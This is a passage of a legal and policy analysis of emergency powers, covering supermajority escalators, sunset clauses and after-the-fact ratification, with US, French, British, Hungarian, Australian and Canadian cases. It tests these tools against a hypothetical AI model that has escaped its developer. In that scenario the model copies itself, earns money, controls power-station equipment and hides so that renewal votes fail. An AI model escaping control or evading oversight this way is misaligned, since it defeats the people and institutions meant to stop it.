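Congress could also repeal the escalator by an ordinary vote. Ackerman thought this would be politically difficult, since repeal during a panic would look like an attack on the constitution's safeguards. If Congress repealed it anyway, he wanted courts to treat the repeal as a warning and examine the new powers more strictly.

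His argument that Congress may impose supermajorities is narrow. He generally opposed letting one Congress bind the next, and in the 1990s he had campaigned against a 60 percent rule for tax increases. He made an exception because the US constitution allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, only in cases of rebellion or invasion. That reasoning does not apply to an AI law that detains nobody, so such a law would need a different constitutional defence.

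Adrian Vermeule raised a more basic difficulty in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), arguing that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. If politicians are as prone to panic and opportunism as Ackerman says, it is hard to see why they would pass a law restraining themselves, or keep it. Ackerman hoped that Congress would act in a calm period, but he conceded that it might instead pass a bad law that gave sweeping powers more legitimacy.

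### When the danger keeps growing

Ackerman's trigger requires an attack, so it would not be met in the test case, where the escaped model has not killed anyone. Waiting for deaths would defeat the aim of stopping the copies from spreading. Ackerman required an attack because everyone could see that it had happened, and a law could preserve that advantage by requiring a confirmed escape instead. The developer could give its records to independent engineers, who would check whether a copy had run outside the developer's control.

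*This Is Not a War* contains a hypothetical that is closer to the test case than terrorism is. A deadly virus escapes from a government laboratory, and officials want to quarantine the neighbours for sixty days, although each is probably healthy. Ackerman thought this would be morally acceptable if the government treated them decently and covered their losses. He also expected the public to sympathise with those quarantined, which makes abuse less likely than in a hunt for terrorists.

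Order A, the shutdown of the machines running the model, resembles this quarantine. The executive's first week is long enough to carry it out. Compensating the cloud companies' other customers from the agency's budget would discourage officials from shutting down more machines than necessary. If engineers soon confirm that the copies are gone, Order A will end before renewing it would require the larger majorities.

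Order B, the inspection of cloud providers, fits the escalator better. Inspectors may repeatedly ask for two more months, and the opposition could read their files and judge whether the search was finding anything. The committees matter especially here because the customers may never hear of the inspections. Ackerman suggested that services might have to delete surveillance data when an emergency ended, though he called this a partial solution.

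Requiring more votes for each renewal is a serious problem if copies of an escaped model keep spreading. After a terrorist attack, the police gradually identify the conspirators and the public calms down, so it makes sense to make each renewal harder than the last. But an escaped model could become more dangerous over the same months by copying itself, earning money and gaining access to more machines.

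Suppose that on 8 September investigators report that there are more copies of the AI than in March, and that some now control equipment in power stations. The House votes 340 to 95 to continue the emergency. That is 78 percent, eight votes short of the 348 needed, so the emergency ends. The inspectors have to leave, and the cloud companies may switch their machines back on. Until 8 November, a new emergency would also need 348 votes.

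Ackerman would probably reply that such an obvious danger would persuade more than 80 percent of the House. It might if everyone could see it, but the evidence could be technical and partly secret, and a capable model might avoid drawing attention. Tribe and Gudridge had warned that terrorists could use the statute as a road map, and Ackerman answered that few terrorist commanders plan their attacks around another country's laws. An AI model could easily take the law into account, and it would only have to go unnoticed until a renewal vote failed.

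The blocking group might also have motives unrelated to the danger. Either party normally has far more than 88 House members, so its leaders could end the emergency with fewer than half their members. They could demand a tax cut or a change in immigration law in return for their votes. That would be unpleasant but tolerable in an ordinary emergency, but if the danger threatens everyone, a fifth of one chamber would have far too much power.

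Ackerman left open whether war needs an escalator, and accepted that almost unlimited powers might be reasonable when a state is fighting for its survival. He also thought a constitution should treat different emergencies differently. Canada's Emergencies Act, which he praised, requires renewal every 30 days for a threat to public order and every 120 days for a war.

He also criticised Poland's constitution for ending an emergency after one extension whatever the conditions, because a government is more likely to break the law when the law doesn't match reality. The September vote would create the same mismatch. A president who believed the copies could cause a catastrophe would probably keep the machines off anyway, and many of the 340 would support him.

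### Repairs to the scheme

The simplest fix is to take Order C, the halt to all large training runs, out of the emergency and pass it as ordinary legislation, since it is not urgent. AI developers would also lobby hardest against this order. If all three orders depend on one vote, some legislators will vote to end the shutdown and the inspections to end the halt.

Ackerman wanted a single vote on all the powers. Cole objected that different powers need different time limits. Ackerman answered that many separate votes would confuse the public and let agencies quietly keep the powers they liked. Voters can follow three separate votes, though his concerns are a good reason not to hold thirty.

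Moving Order C could, oddly, make a permanent halt easier to pass than the renewal of a temporary one. A permanent halt would need only 218 House votes and, in practice, 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, while a renewal could need 348 representatives and 80 senators. A majority frustrated by the escalator might try to make Orders A and B permanent too. To guard against this, Ackerman proposed that courts strictly review any new powers passed during an emergency, and an AI version would need the same rule.

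Congress could also cap the escalator at 60 percent. Ending the emergency would then take 175 House members instead of 88. Neither party has held 261 House seats since the early 1990s, so renewal would still normally need votes from both. The cap would have saved the response in September, but it would let a lasting coalition of 261 members keep an emergency going after the danger had passed.

A better version would tie the threshold to evidence. Renewal would need 60 percent if independent engineers had confirmed a running copy since the last vote, and would otherwise follow Ackerman's full schedule. With new copies confirmed in August, the 340 votes would be enough. If nobody had found one since June, 88 members could end the emergency. The opposition-led committee should choose the engineers, because officials who want to keep their powers have a reason to overstate the number of copies.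 This rule would still fail if a model hid successfully, although the government's inspections would also be finding little by then.

Machines known to contain a copy of the model should not automatically restart when the emergency ends. Ackerman faced a similar problem with detainees, and he would have required prosecutors to take each case to an ordinary court. A judge could likewise order that particular machines stay off if the government showed that the model was on them. The 88 members could then end the general power to shut down machines without releasing the copies already found. The inspections would still stop, so the search for the remaining copies would depend on ordinary warrants.

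## Sunset clauses: powers that end unless renewed

Ackerman wanted countries to set their emergency rules before a crisis. Legislatures more often wait for the crisis and then pass a temporary law. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino drew this distinction in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). In their constitutional model, which descends from the Roman dictatorship, the constitution already contains emergency powers and somebody activates them. In their legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that gives the executive temporary extra powers for that emergency.

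Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had come to prefer statutes to constitutional emergency powers. For instance, after the Paris attacks of November 2015, President Hollande relied on a 1955 law rather than Article 16 of the French constitution. Legislators can fit the powers in a new statute to the crisis, and courts can review it like any other law. But a statute can also stay in force indefinitely, and people may stop noticing it. The usual safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

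### What happens if nobody acts

Legislators often find it easier to do nothing than to pass a law, so it matters a great deal whether an emergency power ends or continues when they don't act.

Suppose the president and the Senate want to keep one of the president's emergency powers, but the House opposes it. If the power has a sunset clause, the House can end it by declining to pass a renewal. If the power continues until Congress stops it, the House needs the Senate to pass a bill ending it and the president to sign that bill.

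Many emergency laws set an end date and require a review, but still let the power continue if the legislature does nothing. The US National Emergencies Act is the best-documented example.

### The National Emergencies Act and its lost veto

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying the effects of ending what was thought to be the country's only state of emergency, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found four, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts. The oldest, according to the Cato Institute, was a banking emergency from 1933.

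The act of 1976 cancelled the powers that came with those four emergencies and put three checks on new ones:

- An emergency would lapse on its anniversary unless the president gave notice that it would continue.
- Each chamber of Congress would meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.
- The two chambers could end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which takes simple majorities and no presidential signature.

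Congress soon stopped holding the six-monthly reviews. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman had led the work on the act, reviewed the Iran emergency twice in the 1979–80 Congress. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another review until a member introduced a resolution in the 2005–06 Congress. The act sets deadlines but no penalty for missing them, and Congress now treats the review as optional.

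In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress cancel executive actions without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha*, immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country, but the House overruled them under a statute that gave it that power. The Court held by seven votes to two that Congress can change people's legal position only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply with the ruling. A president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency he declared, and overriding him requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

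In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override, 38 votes short of two thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, which Trump also vetoed, and the Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override again fell short of two thirds. Congress therefore needs two thirds of each chamber to end an emergency over a president's veto, whereas under Ackerman's proposal a long emergency would lapse unless 80 percent of each chamber voted to continue it.

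By early 2025, members of Congress had introduced sixteen resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

Congress can still use sunset clauses after *Chadha*. The president signs the expiry date into law along with the power, and the power then lapses without another bill. If Congress includes a sunset at the start, a single chamber has roughly the control that the Court took away, because either chamber can refuse to renew the power.

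### Forty-seven emergencies

Presidents have renewed emergencies almost automatically. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists every declaration up to 24 June 2026. At least 47 of the emergencies were live, meaning that a president had declared or renewed them within the previous year. Of these, 24 were more than ten years old, including 13 that dated from 2006 or earlier. The oldest is the Iran emergency, which President Carter declared in November 1979 during the hostage crisis.

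The Senate committee was shocked to find four national emergencies in effect. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported 30 at the start of February 2019, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reported 48 in 2025.

The total overstates how much emergency rule Americans live under. Over 90 percent of modern declarations have relied on IEEPA, the economic sanctions law, and many freeze the property of foreign officials, gangs or armed groups. Few members of Congress would vote to lift these sanctions. But the total does show that annual renewal by the president rarely leads anyone to ask whether the emergency still exists.

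Domestic emergency powers can also be renewed without further explanation. In January 2025 President Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration blocked wind farms. He renewed it a year later without further explanation, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026).

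Emergencies occasionally end because nobody sends the renewal notice. The declaration over the 2009 influenza pandemic seems to have lapsed this way, and one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late. A bill before the House, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would instead require Congress to approve emergencies.

### When another law can do the same job

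A sunset can also take effect as written and change very little. The Export Administration Act, then the basis for US export controls, expired in August 2001. A few days earlier, President Bush had declared a national emergency so that the regulations could continue under IEEPA. Presidents had done the same during earlier gaps, and the Brennan Center lists six emergencies called "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", the first from 1983.

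Emergency authority then supported the export rules for seventeen years, until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act, which Howard Lutnick used in June 2026 to take Anthropic's two models offline, has no general expiry date. The 2001 emergency is also still in effect, and was renewed in August 2025.

Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, got around a deadline in a similar way during the pandemic. The Mackinac Center explains that a 1976 state law limits a governor's emergency to 28 days, after which power returns to the legislature. Legislators extended the emergency once, then refused to extend it again. Whitmer continued for five months under a 1945 law with no time limit. In October 2020, after a lawsuit, the state's supreme court struck down the 1945 law, which left her bound by the 28-day limit.

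Postell, who surveyed emergency powers in the states, proposes putting expiry dates on emergency statutes as well as on each declaration. Legislators would then have to review an old law before a governor could apply it to a crisis its drafters never imagined. This would suit AI well, since several of the laws a president might stretch to cover data centres were passed between the 1930s and the 1950s.

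### The PATRIOT Act: permanent, renewed and lapsed

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. The main votes since then show three different outcomes:

| Date of final vote | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 | 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005 |
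| March 2006 | 251–174 (December 2005) | 89–10 | 14 become permanent, 2 continue to the end of 2009 |
| May 2011 | 250–153 | 72–23 | The 2, plus a related power from 2004, continue to June 2015 |
| June 2015 | 338–88 (May) | 67–32 | The 3 powers return after a short lapse, with new limits |

As the first deadline approached in December 2005, a group of senators blocked the renewal and won modest changes, such as a way to challenge the gag orders that came with demands for records. But the main result was that fourteen temporary powers became permanent, so Congress never had to vote on them again.

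The two provisions that kept an expiry date covered roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, and orders for business records under Section 215. Congress renewed them several times, sometimes for only a few months. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything.

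The next deadline came two years later, and this time it gave the reformers leverage, because the programme's supporters needed Congress to vote to keep it. They could not get a simple renewal through, and the powers lapsed at midnight on 31 May 2015. Two days later the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the powers but ended the bulk collection of phone records after a six-month transition.

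The powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate each passed a version of a renewal, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House dropped the bill. The law still let agents use the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

Section 215 is good evidence that a sunset can force a change, but weaker evidence that a sunset leads legislators to discover abuses, since Congress had renewed the power repeatedly before the leak.

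### France: six extensions and a new law

Under the 1955 law, the French cabinet can declare a state of emergency for twelve days, and only a statute can extend it. Hollande declared one on the night of the Paris attacks. It gave officials power to search homes without a judge's warrant and confine people to their home area. Parliament extended it six times. The votes in the National Assembly, which then had 577 seats, were as follows:

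| Vote | For | Against | Extended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2015 | 551 | 6 | February 2016 |
| 16 February 2016 | 212 | 31 | May 2016 |
| 19 May 2016 | 46 | 20 | July 2016 |
| 20 July 2016 | 489 | 26 | January 2017 |
| 14 December 2016 | 288 | 32 | July 2017 |
| 6 July 2017 | 137 | 13 | 1 November 2017 |

By May 2016 renewal was so routine that only 66 deputies voted for or against it. If the law had required a majority of all 577 deputies, four of these six votes would have fallen short, the one in December by a single vote. Such a rule might not have blocked the renewals, since more supporters would presumably have turned up, but it would have required them to attend.

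The expiry date at the end of July 2016 gave France an opportunity to end the emergency, and on 14 July Hollande said that he would let it lapse. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week the Assembly voted overwhelmingly to extend the emergency for six more months.

In October 2017, as the last extension was running out, the Assembly passed a counter-terrorism law by 415 votes to 127. McCarthy Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* describes how it moved several emergency powers into ordinary law, including restrictions on movement, security perimeters and the closure of places of worship. The most contested powers had a sunset clause set for the end of 2020, but Parliament extended it to July 2021 and then made the powers permanent.

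France's 2017 counterterrorism law put narrower versions of some emergency powers into ordinary law and required a judge's approval for home searches. The state of emergency ended on time partly because the government no longer needed it. Legislators who are tired of renewing a power can remove its deadline instead of letting it expire. Congress made fourteen provisions of the PATRIOT Act permanent in this way.

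Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, which parliament regularly renews. One reason, according to McCarthy Johnson, is that other legal measures depend on the emergency being in force. Those measures would end if it lapsed, so legislators have a practical reason to renew it whatever they think of the current danger.

### Britain and Hungary in the pandemic

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, after the Commons passed it in one day without a formal vote. Most of its temporary powers were set to expire after two years. The government also agreed to hold a Commons vote on them every six months, and had to end them within 21 days if it lost. It won by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and in October 2021 the Commons approved them again without a formal vote.

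Members could not amend the motion, so they had to accept or reject all the temporary powers together. One of these let officials detain people who might be infectious. In May 2020 prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the act and found all of them wrong, yet members renewed the power twice before ministers gave it up in late 2021. Most of the remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022.

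The act is therefore a limited success for sunset clauses, because the rules that kept people in England at home came from a different, permanent law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984.

On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree. Decrees normally lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament approved an extension. The new law approved extensions in advance for as long as the emergency lasted, and the government decided how long that was. The opposition asked for a 90-day limit. The government refused, arguing partly that illness might prevent parliament from meeting.

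The government lifted the emergency in June 2020, after less than three months, although critics had expected this law never to end. That autumn the government declared another emergency, with parliament's authorisation limited to 90 days. Parliament repeatedly extended the authorisation until the end of May 2022. By then the government had declared a further emergency, over the war in Ukraine, and parliament kept extending that emergency as well.

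So the emergencies with end dates lasted for years, much longer than the law without one, which lasted for weeks. The government could pass any renewal it wanted because Orbán's party and its ally held more than two thirds of the seats. A sunset clause is a strong check only where the government might lose the renewal vote.

### Whether deadlines lead to real review

Several legal scholars have studied what legislatures do when a security law comes up for renewal, and most were disappointed. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, found that sunset deadlines in American law had not prompted meaningful reassessment. Berman argues that supporters of sunsets, who expect legislators to vote more calmly once the crisis has passed, misjudge how conditions will change by then and ignore how far the president dominates counter-terrorism policy.

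For example, a 2003 Australian law let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, question people under compulsion and have them detained for up to seven days. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) explains that the opposition's support depended on a three-year sunset, which the opposition leader called a "test run". When the three years were up, a parliamentary committee recommended renewing the powers for five years, but parliament renewed them for ten.

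In 2012 an independent reviewer concluded that no scenario, real or hypothetical, required the detention power, which ASIO had never used. Parliament nevertheless extended the whole scheme in 2014, before the next scheduled review, and ordered two more reviews. It repealed the detention power in 2020, seventeen years after creating it.

The British record on terrorism is not much better. In October 2016 the Commons approved without debate five more years of restrictions on terrorism suspects, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws*. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* quotes a complaint from Richard Arkless, a member of the committee that considered the renewal. He said he had expected to learn how well the measures had worked over the previous five years, but nobody had told the committee.

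Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends sunsets with the example of Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Repeated deadlines have brought the arguments over the law into public view. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant before searching the data for Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie in the House. Lauenroth also argues that a sunset in the 2001 authorisation to use force against terrorists would almost certainly have led to a narrower law over time. That is plausible, but a legislature can easily extend a law without narrowing it, as the French and Australian renewals show.

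Evidence from outside national security is also mixed. American states often put expiry dates on agencies and regulations, and Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports economic gains from some of these. The gains came mainly where the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was an active choice, while the dates were only symbolic where renewal was a habit.

Berman's most serious charge is that a sunset can help entrench a harsh law that might otherwise have failed. Legislators who doubt the law may vote for it because it is temporary, and the later review may never correct it.

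The Australian law supports this, since the opposition made the sunset a condition for supporting the law. The PATRIOT Act is weaker evidence, because the Senate had already passed its own version without a sunset by 96 votes to 1, so a permanent law would probably have passed too. In a panic, the realistic alternative to a temporary law is often the same law without an expiry date. A sunset is a bad bargain mainly for legislators who have the votes to defeat or narrow the law but agree not to in return for an expiry date.

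### Expiry dates for the three test orders

Order A, the shutdown of the machines running the escaped model, succeeds or fails quickly, so a time limit of about seven days suits it. The danger is a gap between expiry and renewal. When the PATRIOT Act powers lapsed for two days in 2015, agents could still use them in investigations already open, so the gap did little damage. A two-day gap in Order A would do far more damage if a cloud company switched a machine back on and the model copied itself elsewhere.

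The National Emergencies Act would not clearly prevent this. The Act, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, protects actions officials took before an emergency ended, but says that emergency powers "shall cease to be exercised" afterward. Lawyers could argue over whether keeping a machine off is a finished action or a continuing use of power, and an AI law should settle that question in advance rather than leave it to a court when the emergency ends.

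A sunset clause could set one end date for the power to issue orders and another for the orders themselves. Officials would lose the power on day seven, but each shutdown order would last seven days from when they issued it. An order issued on the last evening would keep the machines it covers off for another week, which gives the legislature time to vote or prosecutors time to go to a judge. Nobody could extend that week without a vote.

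The legislature might also be unable to meet, especially if the model had attacked communications or power systems. Hungary shows the risk of omitting an end date for that reason. The law could instead allow a single pause of a few days in the deadline if the leaders of both the majority and the opposition certified that a vote was impossible.

Order B, the inspection of cloud providers, needs a longer period before it expires. After one week the inspectors would not have found much, and frightened legislators would probably approve whatever the government asked for. After sixty days, legislators would have some findings to judge. The law should require a report on what the inspectors searched and found before any renewal, because Arkless and his colleagues faced a deadline without any information. Members should also be able to drop one inspection power and keep the rest, a kind of choice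 the Commons did not have in 2020.

If Order B lapsed while a copy was still running, the inspectors would lose access to the providers' records, and the providers might delete logs that showed where the copy had gone. Requiring providers to keep those logs for 30 days after expiry would prevent most of this harm without letting officials read anything. To avoid the French outcome, the law could also forbid any vote to make the inspections permanent until six months after they had ended.

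Order C, the halt to all large training runs, belongs in ordinary legislation, but that legislation could still have a sunset. AI changes so quickly that a rule based on this year's models may make little sense in two years. Letting this order lapse would also be less dangerous than letting the others lapse, because the legislature would usually have time to restore the halt before anyone finished a new model.

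As the expiry date approached, developers could buy chips, prepare their data and all plan to begin training the morning after, which might produce a more dangerous rush than the one the halt had interrupted. A legislature could reduce this risk by ending the halt in steps, first for smaller runs and several months later for the largest. It should also keep other laws from depending on the halt. If safety inspections or chip controls applied only while the halt was in force, legislators would face Israel's problem and would renew the halt to keep those measures.

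## Acting first and seeking approval afterwards

A sunset clause limits a power that the legislature has already granted. In the first hours of a crisis, the executive may have no suitable power, or no time to ask for one. It can still act and then seek ratification, which is legislative approval after the fact. Sometimes officials knowingly break the law and hope for forgiveness. A statute can also let them act lawfully at once but cancel the measure unless the legislature approves it within days.

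### Locke's prerogative and Dicey's acts of indemnity

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the executive must sometimes act without legal authority, or even against the law. A legislature cannot foresee everything and may respond too slowly to what it did not foresee. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. He called this power prerogative and defined it as "nothing but the Power of doing publick good without a Rule".

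Locke thought the people tacitly accept in advance any such act that serves the public good, so rulers need not seek approval each time. He also thought that if a ruler abuses the power, no judge on earth can settle the matter, and the people's only remedy is to revolt.

The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey described a milder remedy. Officials who break the law in a crisis remain liable in the ordinary courts, like anyone else. Parliament can later shield them from that liability by passing a statute called an act of indemnity, which Dicey described as legalising illegality.

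Officials could not be sure how far an indemnity would protect them. After the Irish rebellion of 1798, the sheriff of Tipperary relied on an indemnity act when a teacher of French sued him over a brutal flogging. The jury still awarded the teacher £500, though the government later made the sheriff a baronet.

### Gross's extra-legal measures model

The law professor Oren Gross turned this practice into a theory in *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), which criticizes two common approaches to emergencies. Applying the ordinary law unchanged is naive or hypocritical, because a frightened government will break it anyway. Stretching the law to fit the emergency is more realistic, but the exceptions tend to remain after the crisis ends.

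He proposes that officials should sometimes break the law openly, in four steps:

1. The law keeps its prohibition, with no exception for emergencies.
2. An official facing a catastrophe decides that only an illegal act can prevent it.
3. The official tells the public what happened, admits that it was illegal and gives reasons.
4. The public, directly or through the legislature, decides whether to ratify the act.

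If the public refuses approval, or never decides, the official may face prosecution, a lawsuit or impeachment. If it approves, the legislature can pass an act of indemnity or pay any damages the official owes. Prosecutors can also decline to bring charges, and voters can re-elect the official.

Gross illustrates this with a suspect who has hidden a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and will not say where. He expects the police to torture her. He would still keep an absolute ban on torture, because a legal exception would spread to other cases and suggest that torture is acceptable. The police would have to admit what they did, and citizens would have to decide whether to forgive them. Even if citizens forgave the police, the suspect might receive compensation for the torture.

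The uncertainty is deliberate, because an official who cannot count on forgiveness should break the law only when the stakes are very high. Gross also thinks judges could protect rights more generously if they knew officials had a last resort outside the law.

His best example is Captain George Little of the US Navy. During hostilities with France, Congress let the navy seize ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Little obeyed the order and captured a Danish ship leaving a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. In 1815 General Andrew Jackson ignored a judge's writ in New Orleans and jailed the judge. The judge later fined him $1,000, which Congress took 29 years to repay.

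The weakness of this approach is that it relies on officials to confess that they acted without legal authority. Thomas Jefferson believed he had no constitutional power to buy Louisiana in 1803 and wrote that Congress must ratify the purchase, but, as Gross notes, he wrote this in a private letter. An official who can find a plausible statute has little reason to confess. When Howard Lutnick relied on export law in June 2026, for example, nobody in the government asked Congress for forgiveness.

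### Lincoln asks Congress to ratify

Abraham Lincoln came closer to Gross's model. Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter on 12 April 1861, while Congress was away. Three days later Lincoln called out 75,000 state militiamen, which an old statute allowed, and summoned Congress for 4 July. In the eighty days before it met, he took several steps that Congress had not authorised:

- He declared a blockade of southern ports, which is normally an act of war.
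- He enlarged the regular army and navy and called for about 42,000 volunteers to serve for three years. The constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies.
- He had the Treasury advance $2 million to private citizens in New York to buy military supplies.
- He let the army suspend habeas corpus between Philadelphia and Washington. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could do this, and Lincoln ignored him.

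In his message of 4 July, Lincoln told Congress that he had taken the military measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to popular demand and public necessity. He trusted that Congress "would readily ratify them", and believed that Congress could have authorised everything he had done. He was less apologetic about suspending habeas corpus. He asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted to avoid violating that one, and then argued that he had not violated it.

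On 6 August 1861 Congress approved Lincoln's orders about the army, navy and militia as if it had authorised them beforehand, using a clause in a bill that raised soldiers' pay. The clause did not cover habeas corpus. Congress did not authorise the president to suspend that right until 1863, when it also gave officials some protection from lawsuits.

In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against most of the owners of ships seized under the blockade. The majority held that the president did not have to wait for Congress before responding to a war that already existed, and added that later approval by Congress would have cured any defect. The four dissenters thought that ships seized before Congress recognised the war in July 1861 had been taken illegally, and that Congress could not make those seizures legal afterwards.

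Lincoln acted openly and Congress ratified his actions, so the episode supports Gross's claim that the model can work. It is weaker evidence that ratification is a real check. By August the new army was in the field and had just lost the Battle of Bull Run. A vote against Lincoln would have cast doubt on that army's legal basis during a war. Lincoln had also chosen the date Congress would meet.

His own position changed too. In 1864 he wrote that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to preserving the nation. Later presidents have preferred this argument. According to Gross, they have always claimed that the constitution already gives them the emergency powers they need, which would mean their actions need no ratification afterwards.

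### Dyzenhaus's objection

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks Gross concedes too much. In *The compulsion of legality* (2009), he argues that a state that does not commit itself to governing through law in an emergency has two bad options. It can put a veneer of legality over the power of a political elite, or it can accept that law does not ultimately constrain the sovereign. Gross rejects the veneer, but on this argument he has to accept the second option. As Gross himself mentions, an official who may break any law to prevent a catastrophe may also break the rule about confessing.

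Dyzenhaus also objects to weak legal limits. He distinguishes a "legal black hole", where no law controls officials, from a "grey hole", where the limits are too weak to stop them from doing as they please, such as a hearing that gives a detainee no real chance to contest the detention. In *Constitution of Law*, he considers grey holes more harmful because the government can claim that the law is on its side. This gives Gross some support, since an official who openly admits to breaking the law makes no such claim.

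In *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2009), Gross answered that officials who act outside the law remain subject to it, because they must admit what they did and accept the consequences. He agrees that only extraordinary circumstances would persuade anyone to take that risk, and says he intends this. He had already conceded in 2003 that his model puts no firm limit on what the public may ratify, but he thinks no constitution will save liberty if people stop caring about it.

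Gross's answer depends on officials really being at risk. He reports that when people sue US federal officials for violating their constitutional rights, the government is practically certain to pay the damages. He also quotes the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, who observed that American society punishes officials mildly, if at all, for illegal acts that turn out to be justified. It punishes unjustified illegal acts more heavily than ordinary bad policy. An official who expects this will worry more about whether the plan will work than about whether it is legal.

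### Britain's seven-day rule

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is meant to spare British ministers this choice by letting them make emergency regulations without asking Parliament first. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) describes a "triple lock" of three conditions: an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; the measures must be necessary and urgent; and they must be appropriate and proportionate.

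The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. If Parliament is in recess, the government must recall it. Approved regulations lapse after 30 days at most. Ministers can then make new ones, but those also need approval within seven days. Parliament can amend the regulations or reject them. For example, it could keep a shutdown power and remove an inspection power. Even with Parliament's approval, the regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act.

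By March 2022 no government had used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act, even during COVID-19. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told members in March 2020 that ministers had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the act. This has some logic, since Parliament had time to pass the Coronavirus Act. But the government imposed the first lockdown within days of announcing it, using the Public Health Act of 1984, which allowed much more time for approval. The lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May, 39 days later. Under the Civil Contingencies Act they would have lapsed in early April unless Parliament had voted to approve them.

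During the pandemic, British ministers, like South Africa's government, had an easier statute available. A seven-day rule restrains ministers only if they have to use the law that contains it.

The government is now reviewing the act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) invited views from 14 July to 4 October 2026, and the government has promised to respond within twelve weeks of the closing date. The review's priorities are local preparedness, the role of mayors, and whether to bring central government's arrangements under the act.

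It also examines whether the definition of an emergency is still right. The definition covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications or supplies of money, energy or water. It does not mention AI, but an escaped model that threatened the power grid would qualify. Unlike Ackerman's escalator, the act does not require anyone to have died first. Some people have proposed a separate AI shutdown power for Britain, but they should explain what this act lacks.

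### Canada's emergency of February 2022

Canada has tested a similar rule. Its Emergencies Act of 1988 lets the cabinet declare an emergency and use special powers at once. The government must then put a motion to confirm the declaration before both the Commons and the Senate within seven sitting days. If either chamber votes no, the emergency ends. A public order emergency lasts 30 days unless the government extends it, and an official inquiry must follow.

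Early in 2022, hundreds of truckers and their supporters occupied central Ottawa to protest against COVID-19 rules. Others blocked border crossings in Alberta and Ontario, as Lenczner Slaght's *Freedom Convoy* (2026) recounts. On 14 February, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government used the Emergencies Act for the first time. It banned certain protests nationwide and required banks to freeze accounts without a court order, according to *Carney government asks Supreme Court of Canada to overturn Emergencies Act ruling* by the Canadian Constitution Foundation, one of the groups that sued.

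Police had largely cleared Ottawa by 20 February. The Commons confirmed the emergency the next day by 185 votes to 151. On 23 February Trudeau revoked it while the Senate was still debating, so the Senate never voted. The emergency had lasted nine days, but the argument over its legality has lasted more than four years:

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | House of Commons | Confirmed the emergency |
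| February 2023 | Inquiry led by Justice Paul Rouleau | The government met the legal threshold |
| January 2024 | Federal Court | The declaration was unreasonable, and some measures violated rights |
| January 2026 | Federal Court of Appeal | Upheld the Federal Court's decision |
| October 2026 | Supreme Court of Canada | Agreed to hear the government's appeal |

Rouleau reached his conclusion reluctantly. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming and accepted that reasonable people could disagree. Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled against the government, but wrote that he might have agreed with its decision if he had been present when it was made.

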